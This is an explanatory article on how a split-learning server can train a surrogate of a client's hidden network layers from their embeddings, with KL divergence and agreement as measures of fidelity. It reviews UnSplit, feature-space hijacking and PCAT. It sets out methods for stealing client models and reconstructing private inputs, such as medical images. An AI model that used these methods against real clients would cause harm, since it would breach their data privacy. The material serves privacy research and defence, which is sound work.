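# Surrogates of a hidden client network trained from its intermediate embeddings, and KL divergence as a measure of their fidelity

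## Split networks, what the server sees, and what counts as a good copy

Split learning trains one neural network on two computers whose owners do not want to share everything. The client has the data and runs the first few layers, while the server has the computing power and runs the rest. Raw data never leave the client. It sends the server the output of its last layer, a block of numbers called the embedding, the intermediate representation or the smashed data. After training, the two parties can keep the same division of labor to make predictions, which is called split inference. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to earlier work on inference, and *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) extended it to training. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues,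 2018) considers its use in medicine, where radiology centers could train a shared diagnostic network without showing anyone their images.

The client's privacy depends a good deal on nobody else being able to reproduce its layers. A surrogate is a network trained to imitate those layers. It is hard to build because the person training it has very little information to work with, and hard to judge because "a good copy" can mean several things.

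### One digit through a split network

LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, is the simplest test case in *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023). It has two convolutional blocks, which slide small filters over the image and then shrink the result, followed by three fully connected layers. If the network is split after the second block, the client runs both blocks and the server runs the three remaining layers. A picture of a 7 enters the client's part as 28 × 28 gray values, or 784 numbers. In the usual dimensions of LeNet-5, the first block turns these into six maps of 14 × 14, and the second turns those into sixteen maps of 5 × 5. The client sends these last 400 numbers, the embedding, to the server, which computes ten scores, one per digit. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives ten probabilities, ideally with most of the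 weight on "7".

The prediction for an image x is f_s(f_c(x)), where f_c is the client network and f_s is the server network. In this example, the client network has about 4 percent of LeNet-5's roughly 61,500 parameters.

During training, the server also sends data back to the client. In Gupta and Raskar's procedure, the client sends the embedding together with the correct label. The server computes the prediction and the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was, then works backwards through its own layers, updating them as it goes. At the cut, it returns the gradient, which has one number for each of the 400 in the embedding, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes with it. The client continues the backward pass from there. By the chain rule, this is the same computation that a single machine would do. Gupta and Raskar's results are consistent with this. On MNIST,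 the standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, they got 99.20 percent accuracy with a split LeNet and 99.18 percent with an undivided one.

In the two-part arrangement, the client gives the server the labels, which is a problem if the label is a diagnosis. The U-shaped arrangement avoids this by also keeping the final layers, the last network f_l, on the client. The client sends the embedding to the server, receives the server's output, and computes the prediction and the loss locally. *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020) gives examples of where to split a network. With DenseNet, an image classifier, the client held the first four layers, plus the last fully connected layer in the U-shaped version. With U-Net, which outlines regions in an image, the client held the first six layers, plus the last three in the U-shaped version.

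| Arrangement and stage | Client sends | Server sends |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part, training | embeddings, labels | gradients at the cut |
| U-shaped, training | embeddings, gradients from the last network | output of the server network, gradients at the cut |
| Two-part, in use | embeddings | the prediction, if the client needs it |
| U-shaped, in use | embeddings | output of the server network |

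Split inference involves no gradients or labels, as Khan and Michalas (2025) note in their review of attacks, *Oops!... They Stole it Again*. Still, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, consider it more exposed than split training. During training, an attacker has to keep up with an f_c that changes after every batch, whereas f_c is fixed once training ends.

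### Copying a network without questioning it

Ordinary model theft relies on querying the victim. For example, a thief submits images to a company's online classifier, records the answers and trains a second network on the pairs. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call the victim an oracle, and the attacks they develop depend on querying it. A split-learning server cannot feed the client network an input and observe the output, which Zhu and colleagues name as the main obstacle. The server receives thousands of outputs, but it doesn't see the inputs that produced them or control what comes next.

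The server cannot identify the client's network from its outputs alone, however many it sees. A second client's network could flip every image left to right and then apply f_c. If that client's images were all mirror images of the first client's, the server would receive the same embeddings from both and could not tell which network had produced them. The attacker therefore needs other information. Every training-time attack in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues uses either knowledge of the client's model or data resembling the client's, and they leave open whether an attack could work with neither.

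Unlike an ordinary thief, the server has the layers on the other side of the cut, f_s. Training fits f_s and f_c to each other, so f_s gives sensible predictions only for embeddings laid out roughly as f_c lays them out. This restricts which networks can substitute for f_c. An eavesdropper on the link gets the embeddings but does not have f_s to narrow the options.

Beyond that, attacks differ in what they allow the attacker to know or do. Some assume that the attacker knows the client's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, but not their weights. *UnSplit* (2022) needs this knowledge, while *Dullahan* (2024) considers both a server that has it and one that does not. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) objects that assumptions of this kind contradict split learning's principle that the client's knowledge stays hidden. Zhu and colleagues reply, in effect, that the two parties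 must agree on a network and a cut before they can train anything. The founding papers disagree on this point. Gupta and Raskar list the server's control over the architecture among their requirements, and their server sends the client a description of its layers. Vepakomma and colleagues wanted institutions to be able to train together without disclosing architectures at all. The assumption therefore seems fair for some deployments but grants the attacker too much in others.

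Most attacks also need auxiliary data, which are samples of the attacker's own that resemble the client's. According to *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025), these samples need only come from a similar distribution. How closely they resemble the client's data varies between studies. In some of Gao and Zhang's experiments, the server's samples are a small part of the client's own training set, while Zhu and colleagues allow no overlap. Using part of the training set makes copying easier, but it is unclear how the server would have obtained those private records.

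The server receives the client's labels with the embeddings in the two-part arrangement, but not in the U-shaped one. The attacker may or may not have labels for its auxiliary data. Gao and Zhang's method and that of Zhu and colleagues both require these auxiliary labels.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. A malicious server sends the client doctored gradients. Since the client updates its layers with whatever gradient arrives, the server can steer f_c toward a network of its own choosing, and then hardly needs to train a copy. Zhu and colleagues point out that clients can detect this tampering. Gao and Zhang add that it also ruins the jointly trained model, so the client network no longer does anything worth stealing.

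As for why anyone would bother, money is one reason. Gao and Zhang describe a data owner and a computing provider who sell predictions together and share the revenue; a provider with a decent surrogate can drop its partner. The client's data are another. A server can run its own images through the surrogate, train a further network to turn the resulting embeddings back into images, and apply that network to the embeddings the client sent. In the U-shaped arrangement a copy of the last network also yields guesses at the private labels. And a surrogate gives an attacker something to practice on: Khan and Michalas describe attacks that use one to prepare misleading inputs or hidden triggers. (Theft can run the other way as well: Li and colleagues showed that malicious clients can copy the server's layers with the help of the gradients it returns, and Li, Chen and colleagues, in *EMGAN*, reached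 81.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with no training data.)

### Accuracy, fidelity and weights

A provider who wants to drop its partner needs a surrogate that gets the right answers, but decoding the client's embeddings requires one that produces the same embeddings. Jagielski and colleagues give definitions that distinguish such aims. Here, O is the original model and Ô is the copy.

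Task accuracy is the probability, over examples x with true labels y, that the copy's top class equals y. This definition does not involve the original. Fidelity is the probability, over a chosen distribution of inputs, that the copy's output Ô(x) is similar to the original's output O(x). In the paper's experiments, "similar" means having the same top class. Functional equivalence requires Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input.

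A client network does not predict classes, so the surrogate is attached to the original server network and the accuracy of the pair is measured. Gao and Zhang report how far this recombined accuracy falls below the accuracy of the intact model.

The accuracy of two networks limits how much they can disagree. The split LeNet above, at 99.20 percent, makes 80 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test digits. A second network with the same score could make the same 80 mistakes or 80 entirely different ones, so the two agree on between 98.4 and 100 percent of the digits. At 90 percent accuracy, the range is 80 to 100 percent. On easy tasks, two accurate networks will agree on most inputs even if neither is a copy of the other, so high agreement should not be credited to the copying procedure.

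Research on knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", offers a control for this. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) trains another student in the same way from an independent teacher and measures how well that student agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees about as well as the first teacher's own student does, the agreement mostly reflects general competence. Agreement and performance also do not reliably rise together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gains from distillation on small datasets, but *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that student performance on reasoning tasks correlates only weakly with teacher–student agreement, and the correlation is not statistically significant.

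In a split network, f_s can map quite different embeddings to the same label. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple surrogate that reached about the same task loss as the original, but its embeddings differed so much that a decoder built on it did not work on the client's embeddings. That surrogate might satisfy the provider looking for revenue, but not the snoop. An attacker also cannot measure fidelity directly, because that requires both networks' outputs on the same inputs, which only a researcher who holds both networks can get. The server can instead compute recombined accuracy on its own labeled samples.

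Perfect fidelity is rare even under ideal conditions. Jagielski and colleagues gave the copyist the exact details of the training setup, on a dataset of clothing images where the base accuracy was 90 percent. Agreement on test images was 93.4 percent with different random seeds and 93.7 percent with identical seeds, when the only remaining differences came from tiny irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic. Agreement with different seeds fell to 60.2 percent on random noise, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to measure it.

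Identical weights are the strictest standard, and Jagielski and colleagues call it a strawman. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behavior unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer. Gupta and Raskar based a security argument on reordering. A fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent orderings, and for 4,096 neurons, trying them all at one per second would take the server longer than the age of the universe. But the server needs only one of these orderings, and it need not be the client's. The order matters only at the cut layer, because f_s takes its inputs in a fixed order. There the server can use f_s itself as a guide, and gradient descent does not try orderings one at a time. The argument rules out recovering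 the client's exact weights, but a server with the motives above doesn't need them.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Counting matching labels is a crude way to compare two networks. Suppose there are three classes, and the server network assigns them the probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the client's embedding comes in and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) when the surrogate's does. Both favor the first class, so label agreement records a perfect match. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not:

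D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

= 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2)

= 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; dividing by ln 2 gives about 0.123 bits. Single terms can be negative but the sum cannot, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Exchanging them gives a different number:

D(Q‖P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1)

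= −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.092 nats.

The asymmetry arises because each version averages the log ratio using the probabilities of whichever distribution comes first. The difference is small here, but it can be large if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class that the original does not. With Q = (0.7, 0.3, 0), D(P‖Q) is infinite because the original gives the third class a 10 percent chance and the copy gives it none, while D(Q‖P) is only 0.12. Putting the original first therefore penalizes a copy for giving too little probability to classes that have some probability under the original. KL figures are hard to compare unless their direction is stated. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* puts the teacher first and averages the divergence over n test inputs to get a measure of fidelity that is sensitive to all the labels.

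The average KL doesn't show how the error is spread across inputs. It is 0.085 nats if ten inputs each have a KL of 0.085, and also if nine match perfectly and the tenth has a KL of 0.85. KL also has no upper limit, so there is no natural way to read 0.085 as a percentage of success.

The formula also applies only to probability distributions, and an embedding is not one. The 400 numbers from LeNet-5 do not add up to 1, so they have to be converted first. Comparing the server network's predictions instead, as in the example, avoids the conversion. With this comparison, two very different embeddings can have a divergence of zero if f_s turns them into the same probabilities.

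## 2019 to 2022: the first copies made without querying the client

The first surrogates of a client network were built to help reconstruct its inputs. In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) investigated whether a cloud server could reconstruct the pictures that a phone or sensor had run through the first layers of a trained network. A server with a copy of those layers can search for a picture that produces the embedding it received, but a server without one needs a surrogate to search with.

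He and colleagues compared three levels of access. In the white-box setting, the server knows the architecture and weights of f_c, which is plausible because many device makers download a published model and deploy it unchanged. In the black-box setting, it knows neither, but it can feed f_c images it chooses and see the resulting embeddings. In the query-free setting, it also can't query f_c, which leaves it with f_s, the incoming embeddings and some data of its own, much like a split-learning server.

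### A substitute trained through the server's layers

The query-free server puts an untrained network g in front of f_s and trains the pair to classify labeled pictures, holding f_s fixed. With m pictures xᵢ and their labels yᵢ, the surrogate is

f̂_c = argmin_g (1/m) Σᵢ CrossEntropy(f_s(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that g and f_s together assign to the correct label. At each step, the server runs a batch of pictures through g and f_s, computes this loss, passes the gradient back through f_s, and updates only g. To lower the loss, g has to learn to arrange its embeddings in a way that f_s can use.

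The formula does not include the client's embeddings. The server receives them all along but uses them only after training the surrogate, when it searches for the client's pictures with g in place of f_c. The training therefore rewards g for predicting the right labels, while the search depends on g producing the same embeddings as f_c. The simple surrogate of Zhu and colleagues showed that a network can predict the right labels without reproducing the client's embeddings.

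He et al. reported only the quality of the recovered pictures, not the surrogate's accuracy or its agreement with f_c. They mostly measured quality by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, and regarded pictures scoring below 0.3 as unrecognizable. The search procedure is the same in the white-box and query-free settings, so the difference between the two scores indirectly measures how much the server loses by using a copy of f_c. They also built a copy from query results, which helps to separate the difficulty of imitating f_c from the difficulty of doing so without queries. The query-free figures below are for a server with the client's training data and the correct architecture.

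| Layers held by the client | Search with f_c itself | With a copy made from queries | With a query-free copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 convolutional | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.742 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.498 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 convolutional | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.042 |

The row for four convolutional layers is the most informative. A copy made from queries worked almost as well as the original, so four layers can be imitated. Without queries, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.18. At six layers, even the real f_c gives an unrecognizable picture, so the score is not much use for judging the copy.

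He and colleagues also varied what the server knew. Other pictures from the same distribution worked about as well as the client's own training set, with scores of 0.915 and 0.910 for one layer of the CIFAR-10 network. The wrong architecture lowered the score more. When the server used two convolutional layers to imitate one, the score fell to 0.634 with the client's training data and 0.155 with other data. But these comparisons are noisy. On MNIST with one layer, other pictures gave a better score than the client's own, 0.912 against 0.742, for no obvious reason, so differences of that size probably don't mean much. The drop at four layers is much larger, and it also occurred with other data, where the score was 0.172.

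### Changing the client to fit a known network

A dishonest server can also send the client doctored gradients during training. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) used this to reverse the imitation. In its feature-space hijacking attack, the server builds its own network and pushes the client's network to resemble it.

The server's own network, which the paper calls the pilot, maps pictures to embeddings of the same size as the client's. The server trains it together with a decoder, on pictures from the same domain as the client's, so that the decoder can turn the pilot's embeddings back into pictures. Meanwhile, it trains a discriminator D to give high values to embeddings from the pilot and low values to those from the client. In ordinary split learning, the server would now return the gradient of the classification loss. Here it returns the gradient of

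log(1 − D(f_c(x))),

which gets smaller as D becomes more inclined to mistake the client's embedding for one of the pilot's. As the client follows this gradient, f_c moves into the range of embeddings that the decoder can already read. The server does not need to know the client's architecture, or even what task the client believes it is training for.

Pasquini and colleagues' attack accurately reconstructed the client's input images within about 1,000 training iterations for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and in around 3,000 for photographs of celebrities. They tried splitting the client at four depths, which mainly changed how long the attack took and had little effect on the final quality. Replacing the server's celebrity photographs with a more varied collection of faces also made little difference. When they removed all images of one digit from the server's data,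 the server could still reconstruct that digit, although zeros came out noticeably worse than other digits.

But the server does not get a copy of the client network that honest training would have produced, because that network never exists. The discriminator has replaced f_s, so the gradient does not train the client's layers to be useful for classification. If the server later returns to ordinary training, the new gradient may move f_c away from the pilot again.

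The discriminator compares the pilot's embeddings with the hijacked client's only as two collections, so even these two networks aren't trained to agree picture by picture. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the ideal loss would be the distance between f_c(x) and the pilot's output on the same x, but the server doesn't have x. In principle, the client could produce the right collection of embeddings while assigning them to the wrong pictures. The good reconstructions suggest this mostly didn't happen, since a decoder fitted to the pilot would otherwise return the wrong pictures. So the server may well end up with a fair imitation of the hijacked client, but not one a provider could use to sell predictions.

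### Guessing the input and the weights together

Query-free copying requires labeled data, and hijacking requires unlabeled data and a breach of the protocol. Ege Erdoğan, Alptekin Küpçü and Ercüment Çiçek tried to avoid all three requirements in *UnSplit*, first released in 2021. Their server follows the protocol and owns no relevant data. It knows the architecture of f_c but not its weights, and builds the copy using only that architecture and the embeddings. Because it doesn't use f_s to do this, an eavesdropper who knew the architecture could in principle do the same.

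Suppose the server receives the embedding z = f_c(x). It does not know the picture x or the client's weights θ, so it makes a guess at each, x̃ and θ̃, and tries to make the guesses reproduce z together. The two objectives are

x̃* = argmin over x̃ of MSE(f̃_c(θ̃, x̃), z) + λ TV(x̃)

θ̃* = argmin over θ̃ of MSE(f̃_c(θ̃, x̃), z),

where f̃_c is the surrogate and MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two embeddings. The server starts with random weights. It holds them fixed and takes a number of gradient steps on the picture, then holds the picture fixed and takes steps on the weights, and repeats this until the values settle. Erdoğan and colleagues tried updating both at once, but that often gave poor results.

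In the first round, the server searches for a picture that produces z when passed through random weights, so the picture is likely to be wrong. The server then fits the weights to this picture, and the next picture to those weights. Both guesses are meant to improve as the mismatch shrinks, but the mismatch only measures how well the picture and weights together reproduce z.

The extra term in the picture's objective, total variation, provides some information about what pictures look like. He and colleagues had used a version of it in their white-box search. It adds up the differences between neighboring pixels:

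TV(x) = Σ_{i,j} √(|x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}|² + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|²).

With the last row and column left out, a 28 × 28 checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) pixels has a total variation of 729 × √2, or about 1,031, while a picture of the same size that is black on the left and white on the right has a total variation of only 27. Minimizing this term removes speckle and favors smooth areas. The coefficient λ sets the term's weight. Erdoğan and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three split depths and 1 for the deeper ones, where the embedding reveals less about the picture.

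### Why many pairs fit the same embedding

If a weight multiplied by a pixel gives 6, the two could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any number of other pairs. A real first layer, which multiplies pixels by weights, adds a bias and applies an activation function, has a similar ambiguity. Halving every pixel and doubling every first-layer weight, with the biases unchanged, gives exactly the same embedding. But a copy with the doubled weights is a different network from f_c, because it responds to a picture at normal brightness as f_c would to one twice as bright.

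A photographic negative can fit as well. If each pixel value x is replaced by 1 − x, the layer's output stays the same when the first-layer weights change sign and the sum of each filter's original weights is added to its bias. For a convolution, this is exact as long as the layer does not pad the edges of the picture with zeros. But a copy with these weights treats every normal picture as the client would treat its negative, which could make the copy very poor at recognizing digits.

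Other ambiguities, such as the reordering and rescaling of neurons mentioned earlier, are harmless, because a surrogate that differs from f_c only in these ways still computes the same function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) formally describes both operations, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) extends the analysis to convolutional layers and residual blocks. The harmful ambiguities are changes to the weights that a change in the guessed picture can hide.

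Total variation can rule out a lot of implausible noise, but the server can't use it to determine which of several smooth pictures the client had. A picture and its negative have the same total variation. Halving the contrast halves the total variation, so minimizing it favors a faded picture, with larger weights to make up for the fading.

The architecture does restrict the possibilities. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so it can't mirror the whole picture before processing it. This rules out the mirrored client from the earlier example, provided its network must have the same architecture as the original. Reusing the filters also means that one picture provides a lot of evidence about them, because each filter produces hundreds of values in the embedding.

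The amount of evidence depends on where the network is split, as a rough count for LeNet-5 shows. For one picture, the first convolutional layer produces six maps of 28 × 28 before any shrinking, or 4,704 known values. The unknowns are 784 pixels and 156 weights and biases, 940 in all. After the second block, the embedding has only 400 values, while the unknowns have grown to 784 pixels and 2,572 weights and biases. More pictures wouldn't close this gap, because each adds 784 unknown pixels and only 400 known values. A nonlinear network can behave worse than these counts suggest, and having more known values than unknowns doesn't remove the exact ambiguities. Still, the comparison makes it unsurprising that a method of this kind should do best when the client holds very little of the network.

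Engineers have long worked on a simpler relative of this problem, blind deconvolution, in which they try to recover both a signal and the filter that distorted it from the distorted signal alone. Choudhary and Mitra (2014), in *Fundamental Limits of Blind Deconvolution Part I*, give a small example. The signal (1,0,1,0,0,0,0,0,1,0,1) with the filter (1,0,0,0,1,0,0) produces eight ones separated by zeros, and so does the signal (1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,0,0) with the filter (1,0,1,0,1,0,1). The reason is easier to see if the entries are treated as coefficients of polynomials, since convolving two sequences amounts to multiplying their polynomials:

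[(1 + t²)(1 + t⁸)] × (1 + t⁴) = (1 + t⁸) × [(1 + t²)(1 + t⁴)].

The output is the same whether the factor 1 + t² belongs to the signal or to the filter. Choudhary and Mitra prove that, without further constraints, almost every signal–filter pair has the same output as some other pair. They don't count differences of scale, which are often unimportant in signal processing, but scale matters for a surrogate because f_s is suited to embeddings of a certain scale.

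Recovering a client network is slightly less hopeless. Its first layer applies many filters to the same picture, and research on systems with several output channels has found that the filters can be recovered if they differ enough from one another. But activations and pooling discard information, which a plain convolution doesn't.

Even when the correct pair has the lowest error, the server may not reach it by alternating. *Kernel Diffusion* (2023) gives a one-dimensional deblurring example in which alternating updates can get stuck at false solutions. *A Clearer Picture of Blind Deconvolution* (2014) shows that strict alternation with a total-variation term, starting from the assumption of no blur, returns to that assumption in its second step. Many practical deblurring programs succeed because they use a variant that imposes the constraints on the filter in a separate, later step. UnSplit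 constrains the weights only through the architecture. This doesn't prove that UnSplit must fail on a neural network, but there is little reason to expect that a good match to z guarantees a good copy.

### Accuracy of the copies at each split depth

Erdoğan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at split depths from 1 to 6. Their code for *UnSplit* allows depths up to 8 for CIFAR-10, the total number of convolutional and fully connected layers in that network. If depth counts those layers, a client at depth 6 holds all the convolutional ones. The figures below are best read as recombined accuracy, in percent. The original networks scored about 98 percent on MNIST and 71 percent on CIFAR-10.

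| Split depth | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45 | 86.1 | 58.03 |
| 2 | 95.69 | 84.34 | 54.02 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 81.24 | 55.15 |
| 4 | 76.27 | 66.17 | 43.69 |
| 5 | 65.27 | 11.54 | 46.75 |
| 6 | 63.3 | 16.12 | 18.54 |

On MNIST with a shallow split, a server with no images of its own built a copy that scored within one percentage point of the original at depth 1 and within about four at depth 3. The gradient steps must have avoided the worst of the theoretical ambiguities here, since a copy fitted to negative images would be unlikely to score 97 percent.

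On CIFAR-10, the copy was already 13 points less accurate than the original at depth 1, where the server has the least to imitate. "Very close" to the original, as Erdoğan and colleagues describe the copies at early splits on all three datasets, is therefore too generous a description for CIFAR-10. They did not measure how often the two networks agreed, and accuracies of 71 and 58 percent show only that the networks disagreed on between 13 and 71 percent of the test set. By depth 6, the copy scored 18.54 percent, when guessing among ten classes gives 10. On Fashion-MNIST, the copy was close to guessing by depth 5.

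The recovered pictures did not consistently get worse as the copies did. On Fashion-MNIST, their average squared error was 0.197 at depth 2 and 0.167 at depth 5, so they were slightly closer to the originals at the depth where the copy had become useless. On CIFAR-10, the picture error fell from 0.111 to 0.089 between depths 5 and 6, while the copy lost 28 points of accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect if errors in the pictures and the copy can compensate for each other, though it could also be noise. Either way, a recognizable picture is poor evidence that the server has a good copy of the network.

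These averages come from five sets of ten target images for each dataset. Fifty images are enough to show that the method can work, but too few to compare neighboring depths reliably, and some of the variation in the table may come from the choice of images. The method is also hard to scale. Inverting one image took one to five minutes on a personal computer, so inverting MNIST's 60,000 training images one at a time would take six weeks to seven months.

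Erdoğan and colleagues compared UnSplit with earlier attacks by the quality of the recovered pictures. UnSplit did better than the query-free attack of He and colleagues when neither had a relevant dataset, but the older attack depends on having one. A comparison with an attacker who can query the client is more useful. That attacker would need only about 12 queries on MNIST at depth 1, and about 71 on CIFAR-10 at depth 4, to recover pictures of the same quality as UnSplit's. UnSplit can therefore replace a small number of queries, but it does worse than an attacker who can query without limit. On MNIST, UnSplit was also about as good as hijacking until the hijacking server had spent around 1,000 iterations preparing, after which hijacking did better.

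The paper includes a separate method for the last network in the U-shaped arrangement, which assumes that this network is a single layer and that the client trains on one example at a time. The server builds a random layer of the same shape, computes the gradient that each possible label would produce, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one from the client. This identified every label correctly in the paper's tests, and the server could then train its own last layer on the inferred labels. Copying this end of the network is much easier because the server has the layer's inputs and only a few labels to try.

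### The evidence these methods left unused

Gao and Zhang object that earlier attacks by honest-but-curious servers, including UnSplit, require the client's architecture and get dramatically worse once the client has two or more layers. They are right about the architecture but overstate the effect of depth on the copies in the table, which lost only a few points between depths 1 and 2 and fell sharply from depth 4 onwards on MNIST. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* describes UnSplit as limited to simple networks or datasets, which fits the CIFAR-10 results better. Zhu and colleagues tried it on deeper, narrower networks and got no recognizable pictures at any depth they tested.

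UnSplit showed that a server can sometimes make a working copy of a shallow client network without data, queries or any interference with training, so keeping the weights and the pictures private is not enough to protect the layers. It did not show how to copy a deeper client or one with an unknown architecture.

Both passive methods also left useful evidence unused. He and colleagues trained their surrogate through f_s without using the client's embeddings, so the surrogate's own embeddings did not have to resemble them. Erdoğan and colleagues matched the embeddings but ignored f_s, which could have exposed some of the false solutions. A surrogate may reproduce z perfectly from faded pictures or negatives, but it is likely to misclassify ordinary labeled pictures when attached to the server's layers. The server would need some labeled pictures of its own to check this, however.

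## 2023: learning the client through the server's own layers

PCAT, short for pseudo-client attack, gives the server those labeled pictures. Gao and Zhang presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. Their server follows the protocol and knows the learning task, but not the client's architecture. Like the query-free server of He and colleagues, it trains a surrogate whose embeddings produce the right labels when passed through f_s, which should make those embeddings more like the client's. This step doesn't need the embeddings the client sends, so distorting them is not an obvious way to stop it.

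He and colleagues had much more data and used their surrogate only to recover pictures. Gao and Zhang measured how accurate the surrogate itself was, with as few as one picture per class. They also introduced the idea of training the surrogate while f_s is still learning.

### Distilling a whole network

The paper starts with an easier problem, where the attacker can run images through a complete victim network and see the output. The victim, a LeNet-5 trained on 60,000 MNIST digits, scores 98.82 percent. The attacker has 100 images, ten of each digit. A second LeNet-5 trained on those 100 alone scores 73.52 percent.

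The attacker can do better with distillation, in which the copy learns from the victim's probabilities instead of the labels. Both networks' probabilities are first softened with a temperature τ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where the z's are the network's scores. At τ = 1, the scores (4, 2, 0) give the probabilities (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). At τ = 4, they give (0.507, 0.307, 0.186), so the less likely classes count for more. The loss is the KL divergence D(P‖Q) between the victim's softened probabilities P and the copy's Q, and training adjusts the copy to reduce it. (Gao and Zhang write the copy's output first, which looks like the opposite direction. But PyTorch, a common programming library, has a KL function that takes its arguments in that order and computes the divergence with the victim first.)

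Training on ordinary labels is a special case of this. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, write both losses as KL divergences. A label is a distribution with all its weight on the correct class y, and the divergence then reduces to −ln q_y, the usual cross-entropy. The difference shows up in the gradient. For the copy's i-th score it is

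(qᵢ − pᵢ)/τ,

so the copy gets a correction for every class where it disagrees with the victim. Suppose the copy gives (0.507, 0.186, 0.307) where the victim gives (0.507, 0.307, 0.186). Distillation raises the second score and lowers the third. Training on the label would lower both, because a label contains no information about which wrong answer is the more reasonable one. With only ten pictures per digit, that extra information is worth having.

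Distilling from the finished victim raised the copy's accuracy from 73.52 to 82.06 percent. Gao and Zhang then trained the copy alongside the victim. At each step, the victim learned from its 60,000 digits, while the copy was trained to match the victim's current output on the attacker's 100. Although the victim was a worse classifier early in training than when finished, this raised the copy's accuracy to 88.44 percent, still ten points below the victim's.

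### Training a new front end

A split-learning server can't distill the client's network in this way because it can't run its own pictures through f_c. Gao and Zhang's server uses ordinary labels instead and gets its information about the client from f_s.

In the simpler version, which they call Vanilla-PCAT, the server waits until split training is over and then trains a surrogate through the finished f_s, as He and colleagues did. The full method runs during split training. Each time the client sends a batch of embeddings and labels, the server does two computations with the same f_s. It calculates the loss on the client's embeddings as usual, returns the gradient to the client, and uses this loss alone to update f_s. It also runs some of its own pictures through the surrogate and then through f_s, and uses the resulting loss to update only the surrogate. With a learning rate η, a plain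 gradient step for the surrogate's weights θ̃ is

θ̃ ← θ̃ − η ∇ CrossEntropy(f_s⁽ⁿ⁾(f̃_c(x′)), y′),

where x′ and y′ are the server's own pictures and labels, and f_s⁽ⁿ⁾ is the server network after n steps. Vanilla-PCAT uses the final server network at every step instead. Neither version changes anything the client receives, so the client cannot detect the copying from its side of the exchange.

Gao and Zhang tried this on a LeNet-5 split after its second convolutional block, using one labeled image of each of the ten digits. The original model scored 99.18 percent. A complete network trained on those ten images alone scored 51.33 percent, a surrogate trained through the finished f_s scored 83.05 percent, and one trained through the changing f_s scored 90.7 percent.

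Both surrogates did slightly better with ten pictures than the corresponding distilled copies with a hundred, even though distillation lets the attacker query the victim. This is probably because the split-learning server has much less to copy. The two client blocks contain about 4 percent of LeNet-5's parameters, and the server already has the rest, trained on all of the client's data.

Two refinements improve the full method a little. In one, which applies to the two-part arrangement, the server chooses pictures with the same labels as the client's current batch. This reduced the surrogate's shortfall from 1.95 points to 1.09 on MNIST with 25 pictures per class, and from 9.06 to 6.01 on CIFAR-10 with 100 per class. Gao and Zhang suggest that matching labels make the gradients for the two front ends more alike.

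The other refinement skips the first batches, when f_s is still close to random. Starting at batch 100 raised accuracy with ten MNIST digits from 89.57 to 91.05 percent. That gain may be partly due to chance, since the paper's other results for the full method in this setup are 90.7 and 90.77 percent.

### Why a changing server network might help

A surrogate learns more from a series of worse server networks than from the best one, which seems odd. Gao and Zhang say that the evolving targets guide the surrogate more precisely toward the final one, but this mostly describes the result without explaining it.

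Panigrahi and colleagues studied a related effect in distillation, where a student sometimes learns faster from a series of the teacher's earlier versions than from the finished teacher. In their clearest example, an artificial task, the input is 100 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the product of six particular ones is positive. None of the six predicts the label on its own, so it is hard to find out which ones matter. The teacher's accuracy stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply. During that rise, its output is correlated with each of the six numbers, which makes it possible to identify them, but the correlations fade as training continues.

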